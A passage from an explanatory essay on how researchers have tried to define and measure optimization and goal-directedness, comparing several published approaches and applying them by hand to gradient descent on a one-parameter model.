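Whether a system counts as optimizing can also depend on which target the observer chooses. Flint did not count a satellite as an optimizing system, but a reader of his essay pointed out that a satellite in low orbit slowly loses speed to the thin air around it. If the target is burnt wreckage on the ground, the satellite tends towards it much as a ball rolls into a valley. If the satellite has a rocket that corrects its path, it tends towards its orbit instead, and the air becomes a perturbation.

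Ngo thought a preference ordering would avoid the sharp line between target states and all other states. He doubted that the line added anything, because saying that a system is moving towards its target already requires some way to rank states as nearer or further away. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system under some invented ordering.

Ngo answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock stays in the box if left there, and stays outside if someone moves it out. The only ordering that fits both cases ranks all states equally, which Ngo compared to a target set that contains everything. Flint agreed that the rock's degree of optimization would be zero. The exchange made Flint more open to preference orderings, if someone could define how narrow a range of outcomes the system reaches.

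This reply works for the rock because the same ordering must cover what happens before and after the perturbation. Someone who sees only one undisturbed run can still claim that the system preferred exactly that sequence of states. *Defining optimization* calls such targets trivial and says they aren't a serious threat, but concedes that a good definition should explain what is wrong with them.

One repair is to allow only orderings with a short description, or to require that the ordering be shorter than competing explanations of the same behaviour. Flint thought this might work but found it "quite dicey". Yudkowsky had already suggested a version of the second test, in which a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must save more bits in describing what happens than it takes up itself.

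The square-root program passes the first part of this test. Knowing that it finds √2 saves about 33.6 bits in recording each answer, or 672 bits for the answers from 20 different starting points, and the phrase "finds the square root of 2" takes far fewer bits to write down. An invented ordering that favours the exact path of every run saves nothing overall, because describing the ordering takes as many bits as describing the paths.

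Yudkowsky's other condition, that no mechanical description works better, is harder to meet, because the eight lines of code let an observer predict every value of *x* and the final answer. The goal is shorter to state, but it leaves out the intermediate values and the starting points from which the program fails. Which description is better depends on what the observer wants to predict.

### Why not use the loss itself?

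An ordering shows that one outcome is better than another but not how much better. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. A loss gives the size of these differences, so it seems a natural basis for a measure.

However, the scale of a loss is usually arbitrary. Adding the squared errors instead of averaging them doubles the loss for the model with two training examples, but leaves the best *w* at 2.8. A measure suggested by John Wentworth's work converts a utility function (which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is) into a probability distribution and counts bits from that distribution. Doubling every utility also doubles the difference in bits between two actions, so engineers could raise the score by changing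 the units.

Another attempt measures each utility relative to the worst possible one. The score is the share of the default expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Changing the units no longer matters, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score close to zero. The square-root loss grows without limit and so has no worst value, which means we would first have to restrict the range of *x*.

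*Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends without a satisfactory measure. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, reports evidence against the hope behind the project, which was to build a mathematical theory of optimization like Claude Shannon's information theory.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's measures precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its neighbours. Some patterns stay still and others travel across the grid. The rules do not separate an agent from its environment.

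Krakovna and Kumar therefore define an operation that places a pattern *p* in a context *c*, the rest of the grid. If *P* is a set of target states and *C* is a set of contexts, then

*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, from every context in *C*, the grid eventually reaches a state in *P*

The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which this holds. One can instead fix *C* and look for the smallest *P*, which is a candidate for what the pattern appears to be optimizing. One example is an eater, a stationary pattern that destroys gliders (small travelling patterns). In any context that contains only gliders heading for it, the eater ends up alone on the grid.

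A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change turns it into a pattern that is robust for that goal. All the changed patterns must work within the same set of contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the grid. Changing the input to a pattern that implements a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can change the output.

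For the square-root program, *p* is the code, *C* is the starting values and everything else that can affect the run, and *P* is the set of values within 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. The context can include, from the start, the cause of a perturbation that happens mid-run, such as a glider that will later hit a pattern in the Game of Life or, here, a person who will overwrite *x* at update 200.

The definition requires only that the system reach the target, though Krakovna and Kumar also consider requiring it to stay there. The difference matters for stochastic gradient descent on *w*, which eventually comes within 0.1 of 2.8 but keeps leaving that range.

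*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives no numbers, because its definitions depend on the size of sets and changes, and Krakovna and Kumar found no clearly correct way to measure size. They list several candidates, including the number of states, the number of live cells and the length of the shortest description. The same change can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, rotating a glider gun changes many cells but takes a few words to describe.

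They also suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because something in the context can retarget the system. The square-root program has this weakness, since a hardware fault could flip the same bit that an engineer would change to make it find √3.

### Agent or device?

A different approach starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system mechanically or by its goals, and should use whichever explanation predicts better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a probability. A "device" in their terms maps its inputs to outputs directly, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve some goal. If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then

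P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agents the observer considers, and D is the same average over the devices. The inputs are a record of behaviour, a list of possible goals and a list of possible devices.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The possible devices reacted to the cell in front of them and their own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of fixed reactions. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

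| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Switched from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

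The triangle that switched balloons was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Otherwise, the agent's figure would have been 92.1, worse than the device's. An observer whose list of possible agents left out those that change goals would therefore have classified the triangle as a device from the same path.

We can adapt Orseau and colleagues' calculation to gradient descent on *w* by recording only whether each update moves *w* up or down. The agent explanation is that gradient descent aims to lower the loss, and the device explanation is that it reacts one way when *w* is below 2.8 and another way when *w* is above. With their method of allowing for mistakes, 20 upward updates in a row from *w* = 0 have a probability of 1/21 under either explanation, so the probability that gradient descent is an agent is 50%. Orseau and colleagues describe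 a thermostat as similarly balanced between the two explanations.

Now suppose someone overwrites *w* with 5 after ten updates, so that the last ten go downwards. The agent explanation still gives 1/21, because the same goal covers both halves of the run. Under the device explanation, each reaction needs separate evidence, which gives 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability of an agent rises to 85%. The perturbation provides evidence that an undisturbed run could not, which fits Flint's emphasis on recovery.

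But this result also depends on the list of devices. An observer who replaces the list with the single reaction "move against the slope" needs only one rule for both halves of the run. The device explanation then also gives 1/21, and the probability returns to 50%.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea but compare the goal with random behaviour instead of with devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, needs a set of possible decisions, a utility function and a model or simulation of what each decision leads to. For a single decision, it works as follows:

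1. Assume that the system picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is large the system nearly always picks the best option.
2. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gives to the system's choices, and subtract the average for a random guess.

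Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its choices with an average logarithm of −0.50. A random guess gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. (These are natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals one bit.)

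This score does not depend on the units of utility, because doubling the utility halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. It is also zero for anything the decision cannot affect. A system that always does the worst thing scores as highly as one that always does the best, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

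When nobody knows the goal, their method searches for the utility function that predicts the behaviour best. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent tries to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment, they made the goal larger and scored the best policy for each size:

| Length of goal, in squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
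|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly at the last step. It falls because more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which suggests a narrower goal than the actual reward. With a goal of one square, the second score is lower than the first, which could not happen if the search were perfect. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound.

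Another experiment made the policy increasingly random. Between the lowest and highest levels of randomness, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

Kenton and colleagues' test for agents gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label which variables describe mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a degree of goal-directedness without these labels. But it can miss changes in behaviour outside the situations it covers, which Kenton and colleagues' test was designed to detect.

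### Scoring an update

None of these three works applies its measure to a training algorithm. Their test cases were grid patterns, a moving triangle and CliffWorld policies, and it is unclear whether anyone has since scored an update rule. The one-parameter model is small enough to score by hand with MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The example below does this as an illustration and is not a published result.

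Treat each update as a decision and the loss after it as the thing to minimize, so that utility is minus the loss. Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 5.6, which are equally far from 2.8. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves *w* by 1.4 towards 2.8 in both cases. If the only options are to move up or down by 1.4, the scores are:

| Update rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.69 |
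| Gradient ascent (the sign reversed) | 0.69 |
| Always move up | 0 |
| Move up or down at random | 0 |

This is the mouse example with a lower loss in place of the cheese. The two starting values are necessary because, with *w* = 0 alone, the rule "always move up" would also get 0.69.

Adding options changes the result. Suppose the update can also leave *w* where it is or move it by 2.8 in either direction. There are then five options, and the highest possible score is 1.61. Newton's method takes the 2.8 step and gets the maximum. Gradient descent picks the second-best option both times and scores 0.57. The same gradient descent update would score 1.61 under a different utility function, based on the cost that Vastola and colleagues used to derive gradient descent. That cost includes a penalty on long steps.

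If we don't fix the utility function, the measure can become trivial. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Ordinary gradient descent is deterministic, so its score would be uninformative if we allowed any utility function over its updates.

With random batches, the measure can also give a settled run a score of zero even though the run is robust. When *w* is between 2 and 3, the two training examples always move it in opposite directions. Each direction is equally likely, so stochastic gradient descent scores 0 if we record only the direction of each update. Yet *w* stays near 2.8 because the updates have different lengths, and if someone overwrites it with 100, both examples move it back down. The same algorithm scores 0.69 when *w* starts at 0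 or 5.6.

MacDermott and colleagues recognize this type of problem. Their measure depends on the situations a system normally meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they tend to meet different situations. They suggest that scoring a system after deliberate changes might separate real goals from accidental ones. For a training run, this would mean overwriting the parameters and then scoring the updates that follow.

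The measure also can't show whether an algorithm takes an effect into account. In the retraining example, where half the people respond to the prediction, retraining always moves the average outcome closer to 2. If θ starts at 0 or 4 and the options are to move it up or down, a utility that rewards an average outcome near 2 predicts every move and gives a score of 0.69. But retraining treats the outcomes as fixed and would make the same updates if they really were fixed.

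A real neural network has an enormous number of possible updates. MacDermott and colleagues expect that calculating the score may be intractable for problems with many dimensions, and they ran only small experiments.

### Does gradient descent need a utility function?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to treating gradient descent as an agent. The commenter argued that optimization needs only an ordering of states, while an agent needs a utility function to choose between uncertain outcomes. For example, if five outcomes are ranked from A (worst) to E (best), choosing between a 70% chance of D (otherwise B) and a 60% chance of E (otherwise A) requires knowing how much better each outcome is than the others. On this view, gradient descent doesn't make such choices because it only has to find which direction reduces the loss.

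Another commenter replied that, by Kenton and colleagues' definition, gradient descent would be an agent over the parameters. The first commenter accepted this but thought it strayed too far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

The claim about orderings is too strong for training on several examples. At *w* = 2.4, lowering *w* reduces the loss on the first example and raising it reduces the loss on the second, so a separate ordering for each example can't determine which way to move. Gradient descent on the average loss raises *w* because the second example's slope is six times as steep. If an engineer replaces each squared error with its absolute size, the ordering of *w* values for each example stays the same, but the target moves from 2.8 to 3. Gradient descent therefore uses the sizes of the losses to trade one example off against another, much as an agent weighs uncertain outcomes,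 although gradient descent doesn't compare plans.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and finds related problems with the main alternative, looking for goals in a model's internal states. Researchers who do that have to search for objectives that nobody has specified, and need a way to decide which internal states count as goals. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

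MacDermott and colleagues were more hopeful about looking inside models. They thought reverse engineering a network might show which variables it pursues, and that such findings might hold up better in new situations, but they considered the methods too immature. The difficulty with gradient descent is different, because its code is short and completely known, yet people who have read it still disagree about whether the loss is a goal.

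The calculations for *w* support part of the 2025 paper's argument, because the same update scored 0.57 or 1.61 depending on the utility function. But a measurement that depends on an observer's choices isn't arbitrary once those choices are explicit. Orseau and colleagues describe their probability as subjective, but anyone with the same lists of agents and devices would calculate the same value. Likewise, two engineers who agree on the options, the utility function and the starting values will get the same score for an update rule, and can use it to compare that rule with another.
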